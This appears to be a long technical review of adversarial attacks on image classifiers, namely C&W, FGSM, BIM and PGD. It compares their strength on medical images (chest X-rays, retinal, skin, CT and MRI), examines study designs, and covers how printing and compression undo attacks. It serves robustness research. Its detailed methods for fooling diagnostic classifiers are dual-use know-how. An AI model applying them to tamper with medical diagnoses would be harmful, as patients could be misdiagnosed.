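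The new optimiser probably accounts for little of this success, since simple repairs made some older attacks work too. L-BFGS, the early optimisation attack, stopped failing when it used the logit loss. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) modified an existing L0 attack that succeeded on only 0.45% of images against a distilled network at T = 100. They divided the logits by T before the softmax, which restored the gradients, and made two minor changes to how the attack picks pixels. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4% of images and altered 4.7% of the pixels on average. Against an ordinary network, it succeeded on 86% of images.

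FGSM is an exception. Its gradients also vanished on distilled networks, but the attack still failed after the same division by T. Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

### The original L∞ and L0 attacks

Replacing the L2 distance in the objective with an L∞ distance doesn't work well. The L∞ norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient does nothing to reduce the others. If one pixel has changed by 0.50 and another by 0.49, a step can reduce the first while the second rises past it. The next step reverses this, so the search oscillates.

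The original C&W L∞ attack uses a threshold, τ, and penalises every change that exceeds it:

minimise c · f(x′) + the total amount by which the changes exceed τ

The threshold τ starts at 1, the whole pixel range. If the search finds a solution with every change below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and continues from that solution. It stops when it can no longer keep every change below τ. About 41 reductions bring τ down to 0.013, or a little over three grey levels. The attack starts c at a very low value and doubles it after each failure. The result is again a distance, here the largest change to any pixel value.

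The L0 version looks for a small set of pixels to change by ruling out the others. It runs the L2 attack on the whole image, estimates which pixel contributed least to the error, restores that pixel to its original value and freezes it. It then repeats these steps on the remaining pixels until the L2 attack can no longer find an adversarial example. The last set of pixels that worked is small, though not necessarily the smallest possible.

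### What the original comparison found

Carlini and Wagner compared their attacks with the best ones available in 2016, on undefended networks. They counted a success whenever an attack reached the target class, however large the change. For FGSM they searched over ε for the smallest value that worked. They did the same for iterative gradient sign, which is BIM aimed at a target, with steps of 1/256. These are the CIFAR-10 results for randomly chosen target classes, on 1,000 images with pixel values from 0 to 1:

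| Norm | Attack | Success | Mean distance when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | FGSM | 51% | 0.029 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 100% | 0.014 |
| L∞ | C&W L∞ | 100% | 0.013 |
| L0 | JSMA, using logits | 100% | 58 pixels |
| L0 | JSMA, using probabilities | 100% | 110 pixels |
| L0 | C&W L0 | 100% | 13 pixels |
| L2 | C&W L2 | 100% | 0.33 |

JSMA, the Jacobian-based Saliency Map Attack, changes a few pixels at a time, choosing those that most favour the target class. The L2 row lists no other attack for comparison because the main competitor, DeepFool, is untargeted. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary. When C&W could also target whichever wrong class was easiest to reach, its mean L2 distance was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool.

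Under L∞, the big improvement came from iterating. FGSM failed on about half the images at every ε, while iterative gradient sign reached the target every time, at nearly the same distance as C&W. With the easiest target class, iterative gradient sign needed a smaller distance than C&W, 0.0078 against 0.0092, which contradicts the paper's claim that its attacks were never worse than earlier ones. With the hardest class, C&W needed the smaller distance, 0.019 against 0.023.

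C&W gained more on ImageNet, where the test used Inception v3 and 1,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. Each cell gives the mean distance and the success rate:

| Attack | Untargeted | Random target | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM (L∞) | 0.004, 100% | 0.064, 2% | 0% |
| Iterative gradient sign (L∞) | 0.004, 100% | 0.01, 99% | 0.03, 98% |
| C&W L∞ | 0.004, 100% | 0.006, 100% | 0.01, 100% |
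| DeepFool (L2) | 0.91, 100% | – | – |
| C&W L2 | 0.32, 100% | 0.96, 100% | 2.22, 100% |
| C&W L0 | 48 pixels, 100% | 410 pixels, 100% | 5,200 pixels, 100% |

For an untargeted L∞ attack, all three methods needed a change of about one grey level. They differed more when the target class was harder to reach. For the least likely class, C&W needed roughly a third of the change that iterative gradient sign did, although the table rounds these figures heavily. JSMA couldn't run on images of this size because its search over pairs of pixels required too much computation.

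The L2 and L∞ attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, but only about 10 times slower than iterative gradient sign. The L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than an optimised JSMA. Carlini and Wagner did not publish exact times because they had parallelised some attacks and not others. No attack took more than a few minutes per image.

For a two-class medical model tested with an L∞ budget, the closest match in the ImageNet table is the first column, where C&W showed no advantage. C&W had clear gains under L2 and L0, on difficult targets, and against a defence that blocked attacks based on cross-entropy loss.

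### The other attack called "CW"

Many robustness tables contain a column headed "CW" with a fixed L∞ budget. The original attack has no such budget. In these papers, the name often refers to PGD with a different loss. The attack takes the usual small steps and clips to ε, but replaces cross-entropy with the C&W margin:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip{ xₙ + α · sign(gradient of [highest other logit − correct logit]) }

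This version has no distance term, no c, no binary search and no tanh. Mądry and colleagues used it in 2017, calling it CW, or CW+ when κ was 50. *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020) labels it C&W∞ and says it follows the code of two earlier papers. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2022) uses the more informative name PGDCW. The medical study by Ma and colleagues also uses this attack under the name "CW", with 20 steps of size ε/10.

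On a two-class model, the new loss changes very little. The formula above shows that the gradients of cross-entropy and the margin always point in opposite directions. One attack climbs while the other descends, and each step uses only the gradient's signs, so both attacks take the same steps from the same starting point. They can differ only through rounding, or because the C&W loss stops changing once the margin passes −κ. Ma and colleagues gave PGD and CW the same number of steps and the same step size, so on their two-class tasks the PGD and CW columns are nearly the same attack run twice, perhaps from different starting points.

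With more than two classes, the two losses differ. Cross-entropy pushes the image towards every wrong class in proportion to its probability, whereas the margin loss pushes it towards only the most probable wrong class. Which works better depends on the model. Mądry and colleagues found the margin loss slightly weaker against their adversarially trained networks. On handwritten digits, 40 steps with the margin loss left accuracy at 94.0%, 0.8 points higher than 40 steps with cross-entropy, and setting κ to 50 barely changed the result. On CIFAR-10, 30 steps with the margin loss left accuracy at 46.8%, one point higher than only 20 steps with cross-entropy.

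Croce and Hein got the opposite result over a wider range of models. They ran PGD with momentum on 43 published models trained to resist L∞ attacks. The average robust accuracy was 54.8% with the cross-entropy loss and 50.4% with the margin loss. A model can also become specialised against one loss. In *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, training on larger PGD perturbations kept raising accuracy under PGD while accuracy under the paper's C&W∞ attack fell. A simple precaution is to run the attack with each loss and count an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly both times.

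### Why the two kinds of result don't compare

The original attack yields a distance, while the PGD version yields a success rate at a chosen ε. "100% success" for the original attack therefore means that the search found an error for every image at some distance, perhaps a large one, whereas for the PGD version it means that every image had an error within ε.

Testers can't calculate robust accuracy from mean distances either. Suppose the original L∞ attack on one model finds errors one grey level away for nine images and 31 levels away for a tenth, giving a mean of 4. On a second model, it finds errors exactly 4 levels away for all ten images, so the mean is also 4. At a budget of 2 levels, robust accuracy measured by this attack would be 10% for the first model and 100% for the second. With the distance for each image, a tester could count how many exceed a given ε and get robust accuracy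 at every budget from one run.

If the original attack was the L2 version, even the individual distances don't show whether each change fits an L∞ budget, and one would need the altered images themselves. In an image with 150,528 values, a change with an L2 norm of 1 could have any L∞ norm from 0.0026 to 1. The L2 attack also doesn't minimize the largest change to any single value, so when the altered image it finds exceeds an L∞ budget, a different one within the budget may still fool the classifier.

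With κ = 0, the original attack stops at the border, where the wrong class barely has the highest score. The PGD version can push the image further into the wrong class, as far as the budget and κ allow, which usually makes the classifier more confident in its error.

*Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Takahashi, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers of different depths with PGD, AutoAttack (a fixed ensemble of four attacks) and the C&W L2 attack. It reported success rates at set L∞ budgets for PGD and AutoAttack, and for C&W it reported how large the changes had to be before every attack succeeded. At ε = 1/255, the success rates fell as the models got deeper. At 4/255, nearly all the attacks succeeded, so the rates no longer separated the models well. The C&W distances still showed that deeper models needed larger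 changes.

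## How much further do these attacks lower accuracy on medical images than FGSM does?

At the same budget, BIM and the C&W attack sometimes lower a medical classifier's accuracy by 30 percentage points more than FGSM does, and sometimes by less than two points more. Much of this variation arises because FGSM sometimes fools the classifier on nearly every image, so a stronger attack can barely lower accuracy further. Ma and colleagues give the clearest comparison because they ran all the attacks on the same networks at the same budgets.

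### Retinal, chest and skin images

Their three two-class test sets contained 10,644 retinal photographs, 8,383 chest X-rays and only 533 images of moles. They also trained two chest X-ray networks with more classes. One classified images as no finding, pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) or mass, and the other had nodule as a fourth class.

All the attacks were untargeted and white-box, with L∞ budgets from 0.2/255 to 5/255. BIM ran for 40 steps of ε/40, while PGD and C&W each ran for 20 steps of ε/10. The C&W attack here is the budgeted L∞ variant, which is PGD with the margin loss. At ε = 1/255, the two-class networks had these accuracies:

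| Attack | Retina | Chest | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.03% | 93.99% | 87.62% |
| FGSM | 1.15% | 1.90% | 29.98% |
| BIM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.21% |
| PGD | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.43% |
| C&W (budgeted L∞) | 0.04% | 0.00% | 0.21% |

All three classifiers are practically equal in their resistance to BIM, so a tester who ran only FGSM would wrongly conclude that the skin classifier resists attack far better than the other two.

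The accuracies reported for attacked skin images are probably percentages of the 467 images that the network classified correctly before the attack, not of all 533, because only percentages of 467 correspond to whole numbers of images. Of those 467, 140 were still classified correctly under FGSM, two under PGD and one under BIM. As a share of the full test set, the FGSM figure would be about 26%.

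BIM takes 40 steps of ε/40, which add up to ε. If the sign of a pixel's gradient never changed, BIM would change that pixel exactly as FGSM does. All of BIM's advantage over FGSM in this experiment therefore comes from gradients that changed sign between steps, even though ε was only 1/255.

These settings also handicap BIM. Its steps add up to only ε, so a pixel value that moves in the wrong direction on one step can reach at most 95% of the limit, and one that does so on ten steps can reach at most half. The steps of PGD and C&W add up to 2ε, enough to move a pixel value from one limit to the other.

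That may be why BIM came third at a smaller budget. At ε = 0.3/255, the chest networks had these accuracies:

| Attack | 2 classes | 3 classes | 4 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
| BIM | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| C&W (budgeted L∞) | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

On the two-class chest task, BIM lowers the same classifier's accuracy by 14.7 points more than FGSM does at a budget of 0.3/255, but by only 1.9 points more at 1/255. Neither attack has any effect at a budget of zero, and both succeed when the budget is large enough, so the gap appears only at budgets in between. A comparison at a single budget can therefore make FGSM look almost as effective as BIM or far less effective. The skin result suggests that the gap closes at different budgets for different datasets.

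C&W was the strongest attack on the two-class chest network by only 0.07 points, or about six X-rays. The formula for the cross-entropy gradient showed that PGD and this version of C&W take the same steps on a two-class task, so the difference probably comes from their random starts. With three classes, the two losses differ, and C&W was weaker than both BIM and PGD, leaving about six times as many images correctly classified as PGD did. On these networks, the large improvement over FGSM came from taking several steps, and the C&W loss added little or nothing.

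Ma and colleagues conclude from the second table that classifiers with more classes are easier to attack. The FGSM results fit that well at 0.3/255, but at 1/255 accuracy was 1.90%, 2.14% and 0.74% for two, three and four classes, which is not a steady decline. Errors are also milder with more classes. A nodule and a mass differ mainly in size, so an untargeted attack on the four-class network can succeed by making it mistake one for the other, even though it still reports an abnormality.

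A more basic problem with the chest results is that the two-class network could hardly recognise a collapsed lung even without an attack. It had 93.99% accuracy on clean images, but an AUC (area under the ROC curve) of only 61.25%. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen diseased image a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing gives 50%. High accuracy with a low AUC usually means that one class is much more common than the other. If 94% of the X-rays were clear, for example, a network that labelled every image "no finding" would have 94% accuracy.

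If the clear X-rays did dominate, the attacked accuracies mostly measure how easily an attack can produce a false alarm and are weak evidence of how easily it can hide a real pneumothorax. The retinal and skin networks performed better, with clean AUCs of 81.91% and 78.74%. Under BIM, the AUC fell to 0.00% on the chest and retinal tasks, so practically every diseased image scored lower than every healthy one.

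### CT, mammography and MRI

*Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, cites evidence that a perturbation of ε = 0.004, or about 1/255, can cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. These figures probably don't show that the MRI classifier was far more fragile than the other two, although its accuracy was by far the lowest.

The experiment behind them used VGG16, an older standard image network, to decide whether a lesion was malignant. The data were 2,600 lung nodules from CT, 1,696 breast lesions and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI, with two thirds of each set for training. The experimenters balanced the two classes, so guessing would give about 50%. They ran FGSM, BIM and PGD, and the figures above are for PGD:

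| Images | Clean accuracy | Clean error rate | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| MRI | 93.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

The last two columns are nearly identical. Larger budgets hardly changed the result either, as the lowest accuracies PGD reached at any budget were 25.6%, 23.5% and 6.3%. This is what one would expect if the attack pushed each image away from the model's own answer instead of the true diagnosis. With two classes, an attack that reversed every answer would also correct the model's mistakes, leaving an accuracy equal to the original error rate.

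If that is what happened, PGD succeeded on almost every image in all three datasets. Robust accuracy would be around 1% for CT and close to zero for the other two if we didn't count the mistakes that the attack turned into correct answers. The MRI model's attacked accuracy looks lowest only because the model made the fewest mistakes before the attack.

BIM and PGD both fooled these three models most of the time at perturbation budgets (ε) below 0.004. The scale of ε is uncertain, however, because the experimenters normalised the pixels to unit variance. If they applied ε to the normalised values, 0.004 means 0.4% of a standard deviation, well below one grey level in an 8-bit image.

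### Two studies that can't isolate the attack

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack*, tested three published designs. One diagnosed melanoma, using attention modules that weight different regions of the image. The second, an Inception v3, graded diabetic eye disease. The third, CheXNet, marked each chest X-ray for 14 possible findings at once. The attack was PGD, with these results:

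| Model | Clean | ε = 2/255, 1 step | ε = 4/255, 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 87.5% | 10.8% | 0.0% |
| Retina | 89.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% |
| CheXNet | 86.5% | 64.1% | 45.5% |

One step of PGD is close to FGSM with a random start, so the last two columns roughly compare FGSM with an iterative attack. The iterative attack also had twice the perturbation budget, so either the extra steps or the larger budget could have caused the drop in accuracy. A third column with one step at 4/255 would have separated the two effects.

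CheXNet looks more robust partly because it makes 14 yes-or-no decisions about each X-ray. Its accuracy presumably counts them separately, so an attack has to reverse all 14 to bring the score to zero. An attack can still change a diagnosis completely. In one example, Xu and colleagues used PGD to push the model toward two false findings, hernia and mass, on an X-ray it had correctly marked for effusion, an enlarged heart and partial lung collapse. The probabilities of the three correct findings fell from 95%, 97% and 73% to below 3%, while hernia rose to 92% and mass to 98%.

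Xu and colleagues also trained a second network to generate perturbations. Once trained, it needs only one pass per image and no gradients from the classifier, but it lowered accuracy less than iterative attacks did. Even with a perturbation budget of 11, the melanoma classifier kept 21.9% accuracy on validation images, and the retinal classifier kept 23.0%.

*Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks* (Asgari Taghanaki, Das and Hamarneh, 2018) tested both FGSM and BIM, but its design made them look identical. The study ran ten attacks on two large networks, Inception-ResNet-v2 and NASNet-Large, which separated X-rays with any disease label from those with none. Before any attack, their accuracies on 200 test images were 70% and 73%.

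In tests by Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues, FGSM, BIM, PGD and L-BFGS all reduced accuracy to 0.00, because each attack included a line search that enlarged the perturbation until the model's answer changed. With no limit on the perturbation's size, FGSM can nearly always find a step size that works. Any difference between the attacks would be in how large a perturbation each one needed, but the researchers reported accuracy and AUC, not distances, so their results don't show which attack needs the smallest.

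The line search did separate the gradient-based attacks from cruder ones. Blurring the X-rays reduced accuracy to between 3% and 6%, and random noise reduced it to between 14% and 48%, but both usually made visible changes. Altering a single pixel never worked. The researchers suggest that one grey pixel is too small a change to fool a deep network, whereas the same attack has succeeded on colour images.

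### When FGSM beats BIM

*Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) still describes research on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers as comparatively limited. A recent study of other kinds of medical image ran FGSM, BIM and PGD on the same models, and FGSM was the strongest of the three in some of its results.

Fime, Samiha and colleagues (2026), in *Secure yet fragile*, tested classifiers built on CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. They simulated federated learning among five hospitals, which train a shared model without exchanging patient images. They compared four ways of combining the hospitals' updates. FedAvg averages all the weights the hospitals train, FedProx also discourages each hospital's model from drifting too far from the shared one, and FedBN and FedPer keep some parts of the model local. The images came from MedMNIST,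 a collection of small, standardised medical datasets, and showed bowel tissue, kidney cells and organs on CT.

On the CT images at ε = 0.01, the FedAvg model kept 66.34% accuracy under FGSM, 74.19% under BIM and 77.01% under PGD. BIM should rarely lower accuracy less than FGSM on an undefended network, but it did here because of its step size. The iterative attacks used steps of 0.0006 at this ε. Fime and colleagues ran PGD for ten steps, and if they also ran BIM for ten, it could not move any pixel by more than 0.006, whereas FGSM moved every pixel by the full 0.01.

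The same paper allows a fairer comparison. At ε = 0.03, BIM's steps were 0.001, so ten of them add up to 0.01, the distance that FGSM covered at the smaller budget. The last column of this table, for the CT images, should therefore be compared with the FGSM column:

| Training method | Clean | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | BIM, ε = 0.01 (can move 0.006) | BIM, ε = 0.03 (can move 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 90.12% | 66.34% | 74.19% | 62.82% |
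| FedProx | 76.08% | 31.31% | 7.30% | 1.76% |
| FedBN | 72.93% | 20.24% | 3.67% | 0.61% |
| FedPer | 40.84% | 6.97% | 1.51% | 0.24% |

When both attacks could change each pixel by up to the same amount, BIM lowered accuracy more than FGSM for all four training methods on all three datasets. On the CT images, BIM lowered accuracy much more for three of the methods even when its limit was only 60% of FGSM's. BIM's advantage was only 3.5 points for FedAvg but almost 30 for FedProx, although both use the same frozen CLIP image encoder and the same scans.

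At the largest budget, 0.05, the CT results for FedBN and FedPer are identical to two decimal places under all four of the paper's attacks. That looks like a copying error, so the results at smaller budgets are safer evidence. A budget of 0.05 was also large enough to make the changes to the images visible, according to the paper's measure of image similarity.

Another result from Fime and colleagues is harder to believe. When they trained the whole of CLIP instead of only its final classification layer, the undefended FedBN model kept 87.87% accuracy on the CT images under BIM at ε = 0.05. Strong attacks reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks on similar datasets to zero at less than a third of that ε. It seems more likely that the attack wasn't working properly than that the model became robust by accident. Rerunning the attack with the margin loss, more steps and larger steps would help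 to settle this.

### Are medical images easier to attack than photographs?

Ma and colleagues say that medical images are much easier to attack than natural images (photographs of everyday things). Their medical classifiers nearly always failed at budgets below 1/255, whereas they say attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 often need more than 8/255. The cancer-imaging review likewise describes medical systems as much less stable than models trained on natural images.

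The comparison is unfair because the medical attacks were untargeted, while the 8/255 figure is for targeted attacks, which on ImageNet must make the classifier predict one particular class out of 999 wrong ones.

Carlini and Wagner's untargeted ImageNet results are a closer match. All three L∞ attacks they compared, including the original C&W L∞ attack, needed a mean change of only 0.004, or about 1/255, which is the budget at which Ma and colleagues' medical classifiers failed. Most of the supposed eightfold difference disappears when both attacks have the same goal.

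The 8/255 figure may also be partly due to a weaker attack. Carlini and Wagner's own L∞ attack made classifiers predict even the least likely class with a mean change of about 0.01, which is between 2/255 and 3/255.

Still, medical images could be somewhat more fragile. The 1/255 figure for photographs is a mean, so some may need more, whereas Ma and colleagues looked for a budget at which over 99% of attacks succeed. On chest X-rays, BIM succeeded on about 98% of images at 0.3/255. On ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues' untargeted BIM left Inception v3 with 31.4% accuracy at 2/255, far more than any medical network in Ma and colleagues' study kept at 1/255. But Kurakin and colleagues' rule for setting the number of steps allows only two or three at 2/255, and such short runs can miss many adversarial examples.

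The ImageNet figure of 1/255 can't show whether photographs are harder to attack than medical images, because 1/255 is the smallest change that an 8-bit image can store. If Carlini and Wagner measured distances after rounding to whole grey levels, their photographs might also have been misclassified at 0.3/255 without rounding. Any advantage that medical attacks have below 1/255 would be lost in an ordinary 8-bit file anyway.

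The oncology experiment had a better design because it included non-medical images as a control. Under the same PGD attack at ε = 0.004, the same VGG16 architecture kept 99.0% accuracy on MNIST digits and 71.9% on CIFAR-10 photographs. Attacks needed an ε above 0.07 on MNIST and above 0.01 on CIFAR-10 to fool the model most of the time.

But the control images are tiny. A digit has 784 pixel values and a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. If the scans entered VGG16 at its usual size of 224 by 224 with three channels, each had 49 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 photograph. An L∞ attack can change every value slightly, and these small effects can add up to more in a larger image. Image size alone might account for the difference. The number of classes also differed, with two for the scans and ten for the controls.

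A fair test would train the same network on medical images and on photographs, with the same image size and number of classes (cats against dogs, for example, for a two-class task). It would then record the smallest change that causes a misclassification for each image. None of these studies ran that test. Their results support the narrower claim that undefended medical classifiers fail with changes of around one grey level or less, roughly the same amount as for undefended photograph classifiers.

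### Do texture and network size explain the fragility?

Ma and colleagues offer two reasons for the difference they believe they found. The first is that fine biological texture might make the network respond to areas that have nothing to do with the diagnosis. Their saliency maps, which highlight the pixels where a small change affects the loss most, showed larger sensitive areas in some medical images than in photographs. They consider this explanation only partial, since many photographs have complex textures too.

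Ma and colleagues' main explanation is that the networks are too large. ResNet-50 was designed to separate 1,000 kinds of object, and they found that medical images produced much simpler patterns in its intermediate layers than photographs did. They argue that a very complex network trained on a simple task develops a sharp loss, which rises steeply when the image changes slightly. Their plots for sample images show this steep rise over changes of up to 8/255.

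A steeper loss doesn't necessarily mean that a network is easier to fool, because multiplying all its logits by the same number greater than one steepens the loss wherever the network is wrong without moving any decision boundary. Training for 300 epochs on two classes, as Ma and colleagues did, could plausibly produce large logits. The accuracies show directly that misclassified images lie close to the original medical images, but the loss plots don't show why. Ma and colleagues also didn't train a smaller network to see whether it would be harder to fool.

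Rodriguez, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness*, did. They trained four ResNets, from 8 to 50 layers deep, and a plain five-layer network called CBR-LargeT. The tasks used chest X-rays, skin images and OCT scans, which are cross-sections of the retina. All five networks scored between 95% and 98% on clean images. These are their average accuracies under attack:

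| Network | Chest, FGSM | Chest, PGD | Skin, FGSM | Skin, PGD | OCT, FGSM | OCT, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBR-LargeT | 88.8% | 88.4% | 92.8% | 92.6% | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| ResNet-8 | 24.6% | 15.1% | 66.3% | 53.3% | 63.9% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-20 | 15.1% | 7.1% | 49.4% | 38.2% | 63.0% | 35.2% |
| ResNet-32 | 5.8% | 0.4% | 53.2% | 41.8% | 67.9% | 38.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 9.4% | 0.8% | 49.1% | 43.6% | 68.7% | 36.1% |

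Rodriguez and colleagues chose budgets of 1 for chest, 0.1 for skin and 2 for OCT, on the paper's scale, because these gave the largest margin between the most and least robust networks. The table therefore shows the effect at its strongest.

The OCT columns show why the choice of attack matters. ResNet-50 looks slightly more robust than ResNet-8 under FGSM, but its accuracy is 20 points lower under PGD. Someone testing only with FGSM could have concluded that larger networks are safer. Accuracy varied between runs, with standard deviations of about 5 to 12 points for these four averages, so the FGSM difference could easily be chance. The PGD difference is large enough to take more seriously.

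Size can't be the whole explanation, though. On chest X-rays, accuracy under PGD falls 73 points between the five-layer network and ResNet-8, which is only three layers deeper, and then another 14 points from 8 layers to 50. On skin images, ResNet-50 did slightly better under PGD than ResNet-20. Some other feature of CBR-LargeT's design or training may account for much of its advantage.

CBR-LargeT may also be less robust than it looks. On chest and skin images, PGD was less than half a point stronger than FGSM against it. The gap could be this small because the loss is almost linear within the budget, which is harmless, or because the network's gradients are misleading, which would weaken both attacks. Rodriguez and colleagues didn't run C&W, whose logit-based loss might have exposed a problem with vanishing cross-entropy gradients.

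Xu and colleagues found a similar trend on melanoma images, where deeper ResNets were less accurate under attack. Under four steps of PGD at 4/255, accuracy was 36.2% for ResNet-50, 25.3% for ResNet-101 and 15.3% for ResNet-152. VGG19 did best, with 52.8%. It has fewer layers than any of these ResNets but normally several times as many weights as ResNet-50, so whether larger models do worse depends on whether size is measured in layers or weights.

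Those accuracies are surprisingly high compared with Ma and colleagues' skin results, where ResNet-50 was only 0.43% accurate under PGD with a perturbation limit a quarter as large. Four steps may have been too few, or Xu and colleagues may have computed the attacked images on one network and reused them on the others. In either case, the networks would need to be tested with a stronger attack computed on each one before anyone used the ranking to choose a model.

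### Patterns that work but break easily

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) offer a newer explanation in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, one that doesn't depend on medical images having a special weakness. They argue that networks learn two kinds of pattern. Robust features, such as the outline of a kidney, still point to the right class after a tiny adversarial change. Nonrobust features also help predict the diagnosis, but a tiny change can make them point to a different class. People generally can't recognise nonrobust features and would take them for noise.

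To find out whether nonrobust features carry real information, Mouton and colleagues borrowed an experiment from earlier work on photographs. They used five MedMNIST datasets, covering tissue slides, chest X-rays, OCT, CT and breast ultrasound. The experiment had four steps:

1. Train a network normally on the original images.
2. For each training image that it classifies correctly, choose a random target class and use 100 steps of PGD, within 4/255, to make the network output that class.
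3. Label the altered image with the target class, so that to a specialist it looks unchanged but mislabelled.
4. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on clean images with their true labels.

The second network can learn only from the patterns that PGD altered, because the labels no longer match visible features such as the outline of a kidney. It still reached 59.24% balanced accuracy on the tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.62% on the chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50%, so those patterns are not meaningless noise. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for each class, so a network can't score well just by favouring a common diagnosis.

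The adversarial changes therefore used patterns that help with diagnosis on clean images. Training a network only for accuracy rewards it for learning such patterns, whether the images are tissue slides or photographs of dogs. Mouton and colleagues did not compare medical images with photographs, so their results don't show which kind is more vulnerable.

AutoAttack at 4/255 reduced the normally trained networks to 0% balanced accuracy, except that one of them still classified a single breast ultrasound image correctly. Adversarially trained networks kept between 57.45% and 73.85%. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels, so ordinary networks can fail almost completely even when an attack has few pixel values to change.

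Relying on more robust features made the adversarially trained network less accurate on clean tissue slides, where its balanced accuracy was 76.08%, compared with 88.55% for the normal network. When Mouton and colleagues blurred the slides, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did better, averaging 45.78% compared with 24.89%. The chest X-rays were an exception, where adversarial training didn't give the best results on degraded images.

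## Do the stronger attacks survive image processing and transfer to other models?

BIM and the C&W attack usually beat FGSM when the altered image goes straight into the network that was used to compute it. If someone photographs or compresses the image first, or a different network classifies it, FGSM sometimes does better.

### Printing and photographing the images

Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and cropped the images from the photos. They held the camera roughly straight in ordinary indoor light but controlled nothing else. They then fed the cropped images to Inception v3, the network they had attacked.

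The destruction rate is the share of successfully attacked images that the network classifies correctly again after some further change to the image. It counts only images that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. If an attack fools the network on 50 images and photographing them corrects 20, the destruction rate is 40%.

Each test used 102 images, first chosen at random and then chosen to favour the attacker. In the second case, the network had to be right about the clean image and at least 80% confident in its wrong answer on the adversarial one. These are the results for ε = 16 grey levels:

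| Attack | Accuracy on files (random images) | Accuracy on photos (random images) | Destruction rate (random images) | Destruction rate (chosen images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| BIM | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Iterative least-likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Photographing the images reversed the three attacks' order of strength. The least-likely-class method, which had fooled the network on almost every file, was the weakest on photographs. Photographing undid an eighth of FGSM's successes, but the network's accuracy on FGSM images barely changed, presumably because photographing also caused some new mistakes.

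For FGSM and BIM, the destruction rates for random images are based on only about 50 images each, but the gap for chosen images is too wide to be chance. The reversal, with FGSM stronger than BIM on the photographs, is less clear at smaller budgets. At ε = 8, accuracy on the photographs was 49.0% for FGSM and 51.0% for BIM. At ε = 4, BIM was still the stronger attack, with accuracy at 48.0% compared with 52.9% for FGSM.

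Oddly, the BIM images that were misclassified most confidently were also the most fragile. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that iterative attacks reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations", changes to many pixels that work only in combination. A camera shifts and mixes pixel values slightly, which disrupts the combination.

The changes to the two pixels in the earlier BIM example are co-adapted in this way. After four steps, BIM had raised one pixel by 1 and lowered the other by 0.5, which brought the margin to −1.25 and made the classifier clearly wrong. If blurring averaged the two changes, both pixels would be raised by 0.25 and the margin would be 0.19, so the classifier would be right again.

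BIM's changes are probably also easier to destroy because they are smaller. FGSM moves nearly every pixel by the full ε, while BIM leaves some pixels short of the limit, so at the same ε its overall change is usually smaller. For both attacks, smaller changes were easier to destroy. At ε = 2, photographing random images undid 61.1% of FGSM's successes and 71.7% of BIM's.

### Compression and the handling of medical images

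Kurakin and colleagues applied simple changes to 1,000 images by computer, again at ε = 16, to find out which part of the process undid the adversarial examples. Adjusting brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid many more, up to 80–90% for the iterative methods. No change undid every example, and FGSM's were the hardest to undo.

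JPEG saves space by storing fine detail less precisely than broad shapes, because people are less likely to notice the loss of fine detail. *Shield* (2018) proposes compression as a defence and argues that attacks tend to add this sort of detail. Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) found in *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* that compression often restored much of the accuracy lost to small FGSM changes but was not enough for larger ones.

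Attacks that look for the smallest possible change should be the easiest to disrupt with image processing. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) reports that JPEG compression easily removed the changes made by DeepFool, which stops soon after crossing a class boundary. The original C&W L2 attack with κ = 0 also stops at the boundary, so it probably has the same weakness. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats raised accuracy under FGSM and BIM, and that JPEG2000 worked better, especially at high compression.

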